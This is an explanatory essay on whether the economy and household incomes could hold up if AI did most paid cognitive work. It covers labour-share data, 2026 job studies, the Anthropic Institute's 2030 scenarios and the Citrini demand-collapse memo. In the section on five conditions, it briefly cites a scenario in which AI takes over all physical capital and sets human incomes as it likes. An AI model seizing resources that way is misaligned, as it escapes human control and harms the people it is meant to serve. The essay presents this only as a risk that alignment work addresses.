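# Can an economy work for most people if AI does most paid thinking?

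## What wages do in an economy today

Most households in rich countries live mainly on wages. A large part of those wages pays for cognitive labour, which is work that people do mainly by thinking, such as management, professional, sales and office work. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of this work. If AI came to do most of it, output could keep growing while the wages most people live on shrank. Economists disagree about how likely this is and what could replace wages if it happened.

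Wages are the largest source of the money households spend and the money governments tax. Paid work also gives ordinary people some leverage over firms and states, because both need workers.

### One year's income, round the loop

Whatever a buyer pays for a product becomes somebody's income. Of every $100 of US income in the third quarter of 2026, employees received $49.60 as pay and benefits, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The other $50.40 covered profit, interest, rent, the earnings of the self-employed, the wear on buildings and equipment, and taxes on production such as sales taxes and customs duties.

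Households pay tax on their income, spend most of what remains and save the rest. Their spending returns to firms as sales, and their savings return through banks and share markets when firms raise money for machines and buildings. Government taxes wages, profits and purchases, and spends the money on salaries, goods and services from firms, and transfers such as pensions. Foreigners buy exports, and some domestic spending goes to imports. Economists call this loop the circular flow of income. They call total spending by households, firms, government and foreigners aggregate demand.

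A dollar that a company spends on a data centre adds as much to that total as a dollar that a family spends on groceries. So output can grow fast while pay falls as a share of income, at least for a while. In the quarter when pay fell to 49.6% of income, output after inflation grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

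Governments depend heavily on wages for revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, name labour income and human consumption as the two main tax bases of modern states, and people pay for much of their consumption out of wages. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue, and payroll taxes, which fall on earnings from work, supplied about a third. Because the income tax also covers dividends, interest and capital gains, the share of federal revenue that comes from work is somewhere between a third and five-sixths, probably in the upper half of that range.

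In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) calls the worry about this tax base overstated and advises governments not to redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline. The disagreement is about whether AI will reduce labour's share of income.

### The labour share and the capital share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets as profit, interest and rent. Capital here means produced assets that firms use to make goods and services, such as machines, buildings, software, data centres and robots, as well as claims on those assets, such as company shares. If workers receive 60 of every 100 a country earns, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%.

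There are two US figures for workers' share of income. The 49.6% above counts employees' pay across the whole economy, and puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of income went to workers. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) noted that corporate profits had reached a record share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the other figure, 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This figure leaves out farms, government and non-profit bodies, and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their labour, which assumes they make the same per hour as employees.

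Both are record lows, but they are weak evidence of an AI effect so far. Customs duties count towards the value of output but go to neither workers nor owners, so a surge in duties lowers the measured labour share even if the split between workers and owners stays the same. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, removes such taxes and finds no decline in the labour share between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. The share had already fallen from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, mostly before modern AI existed. Prakken's series ends before the two latest record lows, so they may still reflect something new.

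Wages can rise even as labour's share of national income falls. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 and the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, workers together receive 80 instead of 60. In the US, however, hourly pay fell 0.1% after adjusting for consumer prices in the year to mid-2026, while output per hour rose 2.2%, according to the Bureau's figures.

### When more machines help workers, and when they do not

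The effect of more machines on labour's share of income depends on how well machines can replace people. Two inputs are gross complements if increasing the supply of one raises the other's share of income, and gross substitutes if it lowers that share.

Suppose an economy earns 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of machines. The number of machines then doubles while the number of workers stays the same. A standard formula for output is

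$$Y = 100\,(0.4\,k^{\rho} + 0.6)^{1/\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of machines relative to the start (so here $k = 2$) and $\rho$ measures how easily machines replace people. A negative $\rho$ makes the two gross complements, and a $\rho$ between 0 and 1 makes them gross substitutes. With $\rho = -1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and with each input earning what its last unit adds to output, the results are:

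| | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Machines double, gross complements | 125 | 94 | 31 | 75% |
| Machines double, gross substitutes | 136 | 70 | 66 | 51% |

In the complements case, the owners have twice as many machines and earn less from them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, explains this with hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to swing them, while the hands gain value. In the substitutes case, extra machines stay useful without extra workers, so most of the gain goes to the machines' owners. Wages still rise a little, but the example only adds more machines of an existing kind. Wages can fall when firms learn to use machines for tasks that only people could do before.

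Trammell shares the usual view among economists that labour and capital have been gross complements so far. In the developed world, the capital share has moved between 20% and 40%, with no runaway rise as capital accumulated. Trammell also cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. The main question is whether AI changes this. Prakken describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as near-perfect substitutes for workers in certain occupations, but nobody has yet shown that this holds for work in general.

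### One working life each

The split between labour and capital would matter less if everybody owned similar amounts of both. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that "everyone has exactly one brain". Skills, schooling and pay differ, but nobody can accumulate a thousand working lives or leave them to a grandchild. People can accumulate assets and pass them on, and reinvested returns earn further returns.

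Wages are far from equal. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026), a governor of the US central bank, reports that the top fifth of households received 52% of all income in 2024 and the bottom fifth received 3%. Wealth is much more unequal. The bottom half of households hold less than 3% of it, the top tenth hold 59%, and the top thousandth alone hold 15%.

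Economists often summarize inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It equals half the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by the average amount. Trammell puts the US Gini at 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, so the average gap between two people is 84% of the average income. For wealth the Gini is 0.75, so the average gap is one and a half times the average wealth. The wealth figure is shaky because Trammell originally cited 0.83, from a report that its publisher has since taken offline.

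Shareholding is the most concentrated of all, with a Gini of about 0.9 or more. No direct estimate seems to exist, so Trammell builds one from who owned the public shares that US households held in 2023:

- the wealthiest 1% owned 54%
- the next 9% owned 39%
- the next 40% owned 6%
- the bottom half owned 1%

If holdings were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9. Holdings within the top 1% are surely far from equal, so the true coefficient is probably higher.

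These figures show what is at stake in a shift from wages to profits. Suppose that ten dollars in every hundred of national income moved from pay to dividends on those shares. The poorer half of the population would get ten cents of it back. (Whether the gaps would then keep widening over time is a separate argument.)

### Three degrees of automation

Claims about AI and wages often go wrong because they slide between different amounts of automation.

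In partial automation, AI does some cognitive labour and people are still needed for the rest. The United States is at this stage in 2026, and in July Barr saw little evidence of economy-wide job displacement. People can move into the tasks that AI cannot do, and those tasks may pay better as the other tasks get cheaper. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, human work keeps a stable share of income in the long run because it is the bottleneck.

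In cognitive automation, AI does most cognitive labour while people still do the physical work. An accountant's work might then be worth very little, while an electrician's was still in demand. In *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) expects cognitive work to lose value first and robots to reduce the value of physical work later. Economists have modelled this middle state less than one might expect. Growiec and colleagues mention it in a footnote, saying that a shortage of AI-run machines may temporarily favour manual workers over cognitive ones. The size of that advantage is unclear, since many former office workers might compete for the same physical jobs.

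Full automation means that machines can do every task that production needs, including physical ones. Growiec and colleagues find that capital's share of income then tends towards 100% and human work's share towards zero. People might still work, and Korinek lists sport, the arts, religious practice and the oversight of AI among the roles that could stay human. Trammell adds that wages might even be very high in absolute terms, while making up a tiny share of an enormous total income.

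An economy where AI does most paid thinking could spend a long time between partial and full automation. We can't tell what would happen in that period from the claim that people will always find other tasks, which is about partial automation, or from the claim that labour's share of income goes to zero, which is about full automation.

### Five conditions

Suppose, then, that AI does most cognitive labour. Whether the economy could keep going and keep most people supplied depends on at least five conditions, one for each thing that wages now help to secure and one for AI itself:

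- Spending: do households, firms, government and foreigners together buy what the economy can produce?
- Household income: do most people receive enough to live on, whatever the source?
- Public revenue: can the state pay for what it does if wages shrink as a tax base?
- Political durability: does the arrangement survive changes of government and the resistance of those who pay for it, even when they no longer need the recipients' work?
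- Human direction of AI: do the AI systems that do the work keep pursuing what the people they should serve want? Researchers call the task of making them do so alignment.

A model or a proposal can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If AI companies put all their profits into new data centres, spending could hold up while households without shares ran short of money. A monthly payment to every citizen would give households an income for as long as the money lasted, but the next legislature could repeal it. Failure to meet the condition on AI itself could undo the other four. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AI has taken over all physical capital and sets human incomes as it likes, "potentially at zero". They assume that this does not happen, because otherwise there would be no redistribution policies to compare.

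## Partial automation by 2030: job figures so far and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios

If AI is already reducing US households' earnings, the loss should appear first in office jobs. Researchers have looked for it in job counts, payroll records and household surveys. Their results differ, partly because they measured different things.

### Job figures to late 2026

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a think tank, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a report on missing office jobs. The researchers estimate that the US would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has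 added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The estimate assumes that office employment would have kept growing at its old pace. But firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and interest rates rose. The researchers say both may have contributed to the decline. It also began within six months of ChatGPT's launch, probably too soon for AI to have started it.

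In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compare workers with each other instead of with a past trend. They use records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and sort occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. They find no widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

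This doesn't mean that 19% of young office workers lost their jobs. A firm that used to take on five trainees and now takes on three widens the gap without dismissing anybody. That example comes from 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, which also gives the gap for July 2025 (about 15%) and relays the researchers' own cautions:

- The gap shrinks once they take education into account.
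- Part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.
- The gap is larger in ADP's sample than in some national surveys.
- Once they allow for each firm's overall hiring, the result depends more on how they set up the statistics.

The last caution weakens an earlier result. In their November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) did allow for what was happening at each firm, and reported a relative decline of 16%. They also found some evidence of an AI effect. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than assisting workers, and it remained when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. So a slump in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation.

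*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, groups new graduates by how exposed their field of study is to AI. For the most exposed, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. They use data for June, July and August, when the newest graduates were looking for work, from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. The official rate excludes people who want a job but have stopped looking. Including them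 adds nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but there is still no significant rise in 2026. Fairlie and Wu do find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely, though this may have nothing to do with AI.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted a job at a software company but took one in a restaurant counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. The Census finding on lower-paying sectors fits this explanation. But it doesn't fully reconcile the results, because a 5-point fall in employment should be partly visible in the household survey, unless the most exposed graduates are too few to affect the average or have gone back to studying.

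The evidence on pay is even less clear. The 2025 payroll study found that firms changed the number of jobs but hardly changed pay. But Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the asset manager Apollo, found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in highly exposed occupations, and no detectable effect on employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure by how people use Anthropic's model Claude. The decline was largest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and not significant for top earners, which is odd because people use the technology mainly for office work. Part of the explanation may be that low-paid workers' pay had risen unusually fast in the tight job market after the pandemic, and that boom then ended.

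Denmark has better data because researchers there can link surveys to government records of everyone's pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this for workers in exposed occupations and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, though, before AI agents were in common use.

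The best-supported effect of AI on jobs so far is that fewer young people are starting office careers. Nobody has yet shown that AI caused a general fall in employment or pay.

### How the Anthropic Institute's model works

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for what would follow by 2030 if AI took over more of this work. The economists do not assign probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper.

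In their model, output is made up of many separate pieces of work, such as reviewing one contract. A firm gives each piece to a person or to capital, whichever is cheaper. If reviewing a contract costs $90 in salary or $40 in computing, the firm uses a computer. AI can also help a person work faster, in which case the person still does the work.

How much one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another depends on the elasticity of substitution. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. If one task becomes 10% cheaper than the others, firms use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it in total and a larger share of their money goes to everything else. This is the same degree of substitution as in the gross complements example above, where $\rho$ was $-1$. At this value their formula for output simplifies to

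$$Y = \left(\frac{\omega_1^2}{y_1} + \frac{\omega_2^2}{y_2} + \dots\right)^{-1}$$

where $y_1$ is the amount done of the first piece of work, $\omega_1$ is its share of spending at the start, and so on. If almost nobody does one of these pieces, its term in the sum becomes huge and total output collapses, however much AI does of the rest. A building firm with perfect drawings and no bricklayers builds nothing.

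The gain in productivity across the economy is roughly a product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of human work that AI can affect, how often people use it there, and the saving each time. In the middle scenario these are 60%, 30%, 40% and 0.45. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, and means that a worker or machine with AI gets 57% more done for the same cost.) So the gain is

$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 \approx 0.032$$

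or about 3%.

Workers and owners of capital then divide this gain. If firms could instantly build all the data centres they wanted, the return on capital would stay the same and workers would receive the whole gain, raising wages by 5.5%. But building takes time and money, so Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. In the middle scenario, the rental price rises by 4.6% and wages rise by only 1.9%.

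Labour's share of income falls at the same time. When AI takes over a piece of work, everything the firm used to pay a person for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. Extra spending on the work people still do makes up for part of this loss, and new kinds of human work can make up for more.

Slow pay adjustment is one of two delays that turn the shift into unemployment. When firms want fewer cognitive workers, pay would have to fall for all of them to keep their jobs, but in the model it closes only half of the remaining gap each year. Meanwhile, firms stop replacing people who leave, and lay workers off only if that isn't enough. About 0.63% of cognitive workers quit in a normal month, so firms could shrink their office staff by around 7% a year without layoffs (a little less in practice, because fewer people quit when other jobs are scarce). We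 would therefore expect a lack of layoffs, such as the Burning Glass researchers describe, in the early stages of an AI effect as well as in an ordinary hiring slowdown.

The other delay is in changing occupation. The model divides workers into two groups, with 62% in cognitive occupations and the rest in all others. Unemployed people look for work in both groups, but in normal times their search outside their own group is only 17% as effective as their search inside it. Korinek and colleagues base the 17% on survey data for 2010–2019, in which 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it in the other group. They lower the 17% to 8% in the middle scenario and 4% in the most severe one. These lower values are guesses, since AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure them.

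### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, that AI can affect 14% of human work and people use it for a tenth of that, or about 1.4% of the total. In the modest scenario, this share grows to 4% by 2030, AI does half of that work without a person, and one new human task appears for every two that AI takes over. In the substantial scenario, the share grows to 12%, AI does three quarters of that work alone, and one new human task appears for every four taken over. In the extreme scenario, the share grows to 30%, AI does nine tenths of that work alone, and no new human tasks appear.

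Even in the extreme scenario, then, AI does slightly less than half of today's cognitive work. These are all scenarios of partial automation.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
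| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% | −4.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

The last column comes from a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Korinek and colleagues asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question, and the column gives the median results. The typical respondent expects very capable AI that people use for only 40% of what it can do, and expects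 a displaced worker to search for about eight months. The medians don't show how widely opinions varied. About 30% thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time. The column is a record of public opinion more than independent support for the middle scenario.

In the extreme scenario, the economy becomes a third larger but labour's share of income falls by a quarter, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. The entire gain goes to the owners of capital, who receive 81% more. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower, and total pay in other occupations is higher by nearly the same amount of money.

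This would not meet the household income condition for many office workers, although the country could easily afford to prevent that. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income of cognitive workers and still leave everybody else more than 20% better off. The wage tax base would be no smaller than in a world without AI, but it would not grow with the economy, so the money for the transfer would have to come largely from capital income.

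The modest and extreme scenarios look almost the same until the end of 2027, so we can't tell from the small effects in today's job figures which one we are in. Those effects fit both a world in which AI never matters much to the economy and the first stage of the extreme scenario.

### From office work to physical work

Wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the extreme scenario, although AI doesn't make those workers more productive, because demand for their work grows faster than the number of people doing it. With output up by 32%, firms would want about 32% more electricians, cooks and drivers at the old wage. Because the elasticity is low, they can't replace an electrician with more software. But the number of workers in these occupations grows by only about 14%, because few former office workers manage to switch. Firms compete for the available workers, and pay rises until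 firms make do with fewer.

Much of this pay rise comes from workers being slow to switch occupations, so it would shrink as more people moved into these jobs. In the long run, everyone in the model earns the same wage, so an electrician's 34% rise would be a temporary advantage even if robots never learned to do the work.

Some outside evidence suggests that workers would switch occupations slowly. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move to a new occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential. But the report projects growth in management as well as in healthcare and construction, so not everyone who leaves an office job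 would have to take up physical work.

The unemployment rates of workers with and without a college degree have moved closer together, according to Burning Glass research that Guastella (2026) discusses in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*. This could mean that manual workers are doing better or that graduates are doing worse.

### How far to trust the scenarios

The wage results depend heavily on how readily the economy can add capital, which nobody knows well. If the stock of capital grows by only 1% for each 1% rise in its rental price, average wages in the extreme scenario end up 9.2% below the path without AI, instead of 9.7% above it. If capital is available without limit at the old price, they end up 30.1% above. Korinek and colleagues assumed that capital responds fairly strongly to its price, arguing that investors around the world pay for computing capacity and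 that builders can finish it within a year or two. Delays in supplying power or chips would make the outcome worse for workers.

How quickly pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose wages or jobs. In the extreme scenario, if pay could adjust immediately, cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI, and hardly any cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, cognitive wages would be 3% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

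A less powerful AI could be harder to deal with than the one in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues combine the AI of the substantial scenario with scarce capital, more automation, slower job switching and no new human tasks. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income is lower by 4.3% of GDP. Restoring the income of cognitive workers would take 84% of the GDP gain, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario. The people who gained from AI would keep little of that gain, so they would presumably fight the transfer harder.

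The model also leaves out several things that could change the picture:

- **Falling demand.** Everything that firms can produce finds a buyer. Laid-off workers can't cause further layoffs by spending less, so the model tells us nothing about the spending condition.
- **Robots.** AI affects only cognitive work. This is the main reason why the scenarios stop in 2030, and the rise in physical workers' pay depends on it.
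- **Differences between workers.** Everyone in a group earns the same, and a manager who becomes a plumber immediately earns a plumber's full wage. In the past, displaced workers who found new jobs lost 10% to 20% of their pay, mostly because they had changed occupation. The model also has no separate place for young people, who account for the clearest evidence so far.

The first and third of these omissions make the scenarios too optimistic for workers. The starting point may also understate the pace of automation, because it relies on data about AI use from late 2025 and counts tasks as zero if AI is rarely used for them.

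### Wages that rise and then fall

In the Anthropic Institute's baseline, average wages are higher in every scenario. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), finds that such a rise may not last.

Kording and Marinescu divide production into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Intelligence tasks are those that people can do entirely remotely. Tasks that require someone to be present are physical, including surgery and classroom teaching, which Korinek and colleagues count as cognitive. Each sector has its own capital, and workers move freely between the two. The sectors are complements. A better lesson plan, for example, still needs a teacher in a classroom. As AI gets better and cheaper, each further improvement adds less to output, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation.

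Automating intelligence tasks affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises total output, which makes workers more valuable, but it also pushes people into the physical sector, where they have to share the existing buildings, vehicles and tools. Suppose forty electricians have forty vans. The first few accountants to retrain as electricians may find plenty to do, since a richer economy needs more wiring. Once forty have retrained, there is one van for every two people, and each person adds much less. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, the gain in output is stronger at first and crowding is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall as automation advances.

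Whether and when wages turn depends on a handful of assumptions:

- **How fast AI capital grows.** The baseline keeps its quantity fixed. If it doubles every six months instead, the fall disappears: wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence tasks and level off some time after it is complete.
- **Whether online products can replace physical ones.** The more easily they can, the more steeply wages fall at high levels of automation. If most patients were happy with an app instead of a nurse, the physical sector would be a poor refuge.
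- **How well intelligence tasks can replace each other.** If they are poor replacements, the rise and fall are both more pronounced.
- **How quickly returns to intelligence diminish.** If they diminish fast, automation adds less to output, so there is less to offset the crowding.
- **How much physical capital there is.** More vans and workshops make each newcomer more productive, and Kording and Marinescu recommend investing in them for this reason.

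Some of the values in the simulation are illustrative. The crucial value, for substitution between the two sectors, comes from studies of labour and capital in manufacturing and may not apply to AI. The model therefore gives no date or level of automation at which wages would change direction.

The two models also give different results for physical workers, because they make opposite assumptions about how easily office workers can move into physical jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that few can, so electricians prosper while former office workers are unemployed. Kording and Marinescu assume that everyone can move immediately, so nobody is unemployed but the newcomers lower electricians' pay. The truth is probably in between, with few office workers moving at first and more later. Manual workers would then do well for some years, until enough retrained office workers arrived to push down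 their pay.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, further automation can lower wages only if the share of people working in the intelligence sector is falling. White-collar jobs are a rough proxy for that sector, and since 2023 their number has fallen in the United States while other jobs have increased, so the country may already meet this condition. Even then, wages fall only if crowding outweighs the gain in output.

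## The Citrini memo: whether spending would collapse

The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out falling demand. In Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), falling demand brings down the US economy within two years. Citrini, a small investment research firm, published the piece on 22 February 2026 as a memo dated 30 June 2028, looking back on a crisis. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

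### The spiral, link by link

The memo's scenario begins with software. By mid-2026, coding agents are good enough that a large company can credibly threaten to build its own versions of the programs it rents, so suppliers have to offer discounts. Suppliers also charge per user, so when clients cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. The suppliers respond by laying off their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

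Other employers of office workers do the same. One company in the memo used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, a total saving of $15 million. Citrini argues that falling sales don't slow AI adoption because firms under pressure buy more AI to save on wages. Consumers' own AI agents add to the pressure by finding the cheapest delivery service, insurer or payment method.

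The people who lose their jobs then spend less. A product manager on $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and others like her push down the pay of existing drivers. In the memo, office workers hold half of US jobs but account for about three quarters of non-essential consumer spending, so a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3% to 4%. Firms lose sales, automate more to protect their margins, and lay off more people. By the second quarter of 2027 the US is in recession.

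Credit losses make it worse. Private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, have lent heavily to software firms, assuming that customers would keep renewing. Those loans start to default in the third quarter of 2027. Much of the money came from life insurers, and their regulators now make them raise capital or sell assets. Markets crash in November. Investors then worry about $13 trillion of home mortgages, because borrowers with excellent credit records can no longer count on the salaries they borrowed against. Missed payments are still well below 2008 levels when the memo ends, so a mortgage crisis is still only a threat. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak.

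In the memo, labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46% in four years. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites a fall of about 5 percentage points in the global corporate labour share between 1975 and 2012. But in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the labour share falls even further than in the memo, and GDP still ends up a third higher. The two scenarios differ mainly in whether anyone buys the output.

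### The market reaction

The Dow Jones share index fell by 821 points on the Monday after publication. The 1.7% drop was concentrated in the sectors that Citrini had described, according to Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026). Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that IBM lost 13% in its worst day since 2000, and that American Express and the private credit firms KKR and Blackstone also fell.

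It's hard to tell how much of this the memo caused. President Trump had just moved to raise global tariffs to 15%, and Anthropic had announced new programming features that hurt software shares, including IBM's, according to Horner (2026) in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*.

### A shift of 20 from workers to owners

To see what the spiral depends on, suppose national income is 100 and 20 of it moves from workers, who spend 95% of their income, to owners, who spend 50%.

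| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 60 | 40 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 60 |
| Workers' spending | 57 | 38 |
| Owners' spending | 20 | 30 |
| Total household spending | 77 | 68 |

Household spending falls by $20 \times (0.95 - 0.50) = 9$. Before the shift, firms' investment and government purchases made up the other 23 (leaving out taxes and foreign trade). They would now have to rise to 32 to keep total income at 100. If they stay at 23, firms can't sell everything, so they produce less and pay out less income, and households cut their spending again. Income stops falling when the 32% of it that households don't spend equals 23. That happens at an income of $23 / 0.32 \approx 72$, so the initial drop of 9 in spending ends up lowering income by about 28.

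The size of the gap depends on who loses the money, because well-paid people save more of their pay. If the displaced workers had spent only 80% of their pay, the gap would be 6. This weakens Citrini's argument a little. Office workers account for a lot of spending because they earn a lot, but each dollar they lose probably reduces spending by less than a dollar lost by a cook.

Citrini uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the economy. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Albrecht (2026) replies that no such output exists, because every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income. In the example, the missing 9 is the owners' extra saving.

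Albrecht is right about the accounting, but it doesn't rule out a slump. If output falls from 100 to 72, income falls with it and the books still balance. Tyler Cowen makes an argument similar to Albrecht's in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), citing Say's law, the principle that producing things generates the income to buy them. Production does generate that income, but people may not spend it.

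### What could fill the gap

Investment in data centres is the most obvious candidate to fill a gap of 9% of GDP. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a large trading firm's reply to Citrini, put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. It would have to be more than five times as large and stay at that level, because the gap recurs every year. Some of the money also leaves the country. The speaker in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, a talk from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, guesses that a third or more of the computer equipment may come from abroad.

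Citrini describes an investment boom in which the largest AI companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter. But that is $600 billion to $800 billion a year, about what Citadel Securities reported for 2026, so it could hardly make up for a new loss of consumer spending. Albrecht also doubts that such a boom could survive a consumer bust, since firms build data centres in order to sell something.

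Lower prices would let households buy more with the remaining 68. Albrecht sees this as the natural brake that Citrini left out. Cowen adds that savings are worth more when prices fall, which also encourages people to spend. But the brake can fail when people owe a lot of money. A family with a $400,000 mortgage still owes $400,000 after prices and its own pay have fallen by 10%, so it has to cut back on other things. People may also have enough of what has become cheap. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, gives the example of lighting, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, though nobody uses 40,000 times as much light.

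In Fornaro and Wolf's model (*Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, 2026), whether AI causes a slump or a boom depends on the central bank. AI raises what the economy could produce by 10% and owners' share of income from 40% to 43%. Workers spend everything they earn, so owners' total income equals what owners spend on consumption and investment. If output starts at 100, that amount is 40, and it stays at 40 if the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged. That 40 must now be 43% of output, so output falls to $40 / 0.43 \approx 93$. The economy shrinks by 7% although it could have grown by 10%. If the central bank instead maintains full employment by cutting the interest rate, which encourages investment and consumption, output grows and workers eventually consume more than before.

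Rate cuts have two limits in this model. First, automation reduces firms' demand for labour, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise instead, and the central bank has to accept some inflation. Second, weak consumption may later push the required interest rate below zero, and central banks can't easily cut that far. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US central bank, has said that greater inequality could lower the neutral interest rate (the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy), according to MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*. But the second limit may be distant. Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, quotes the analyst Gerard MacDonell, who thought in February that the central bank still had room to cut.

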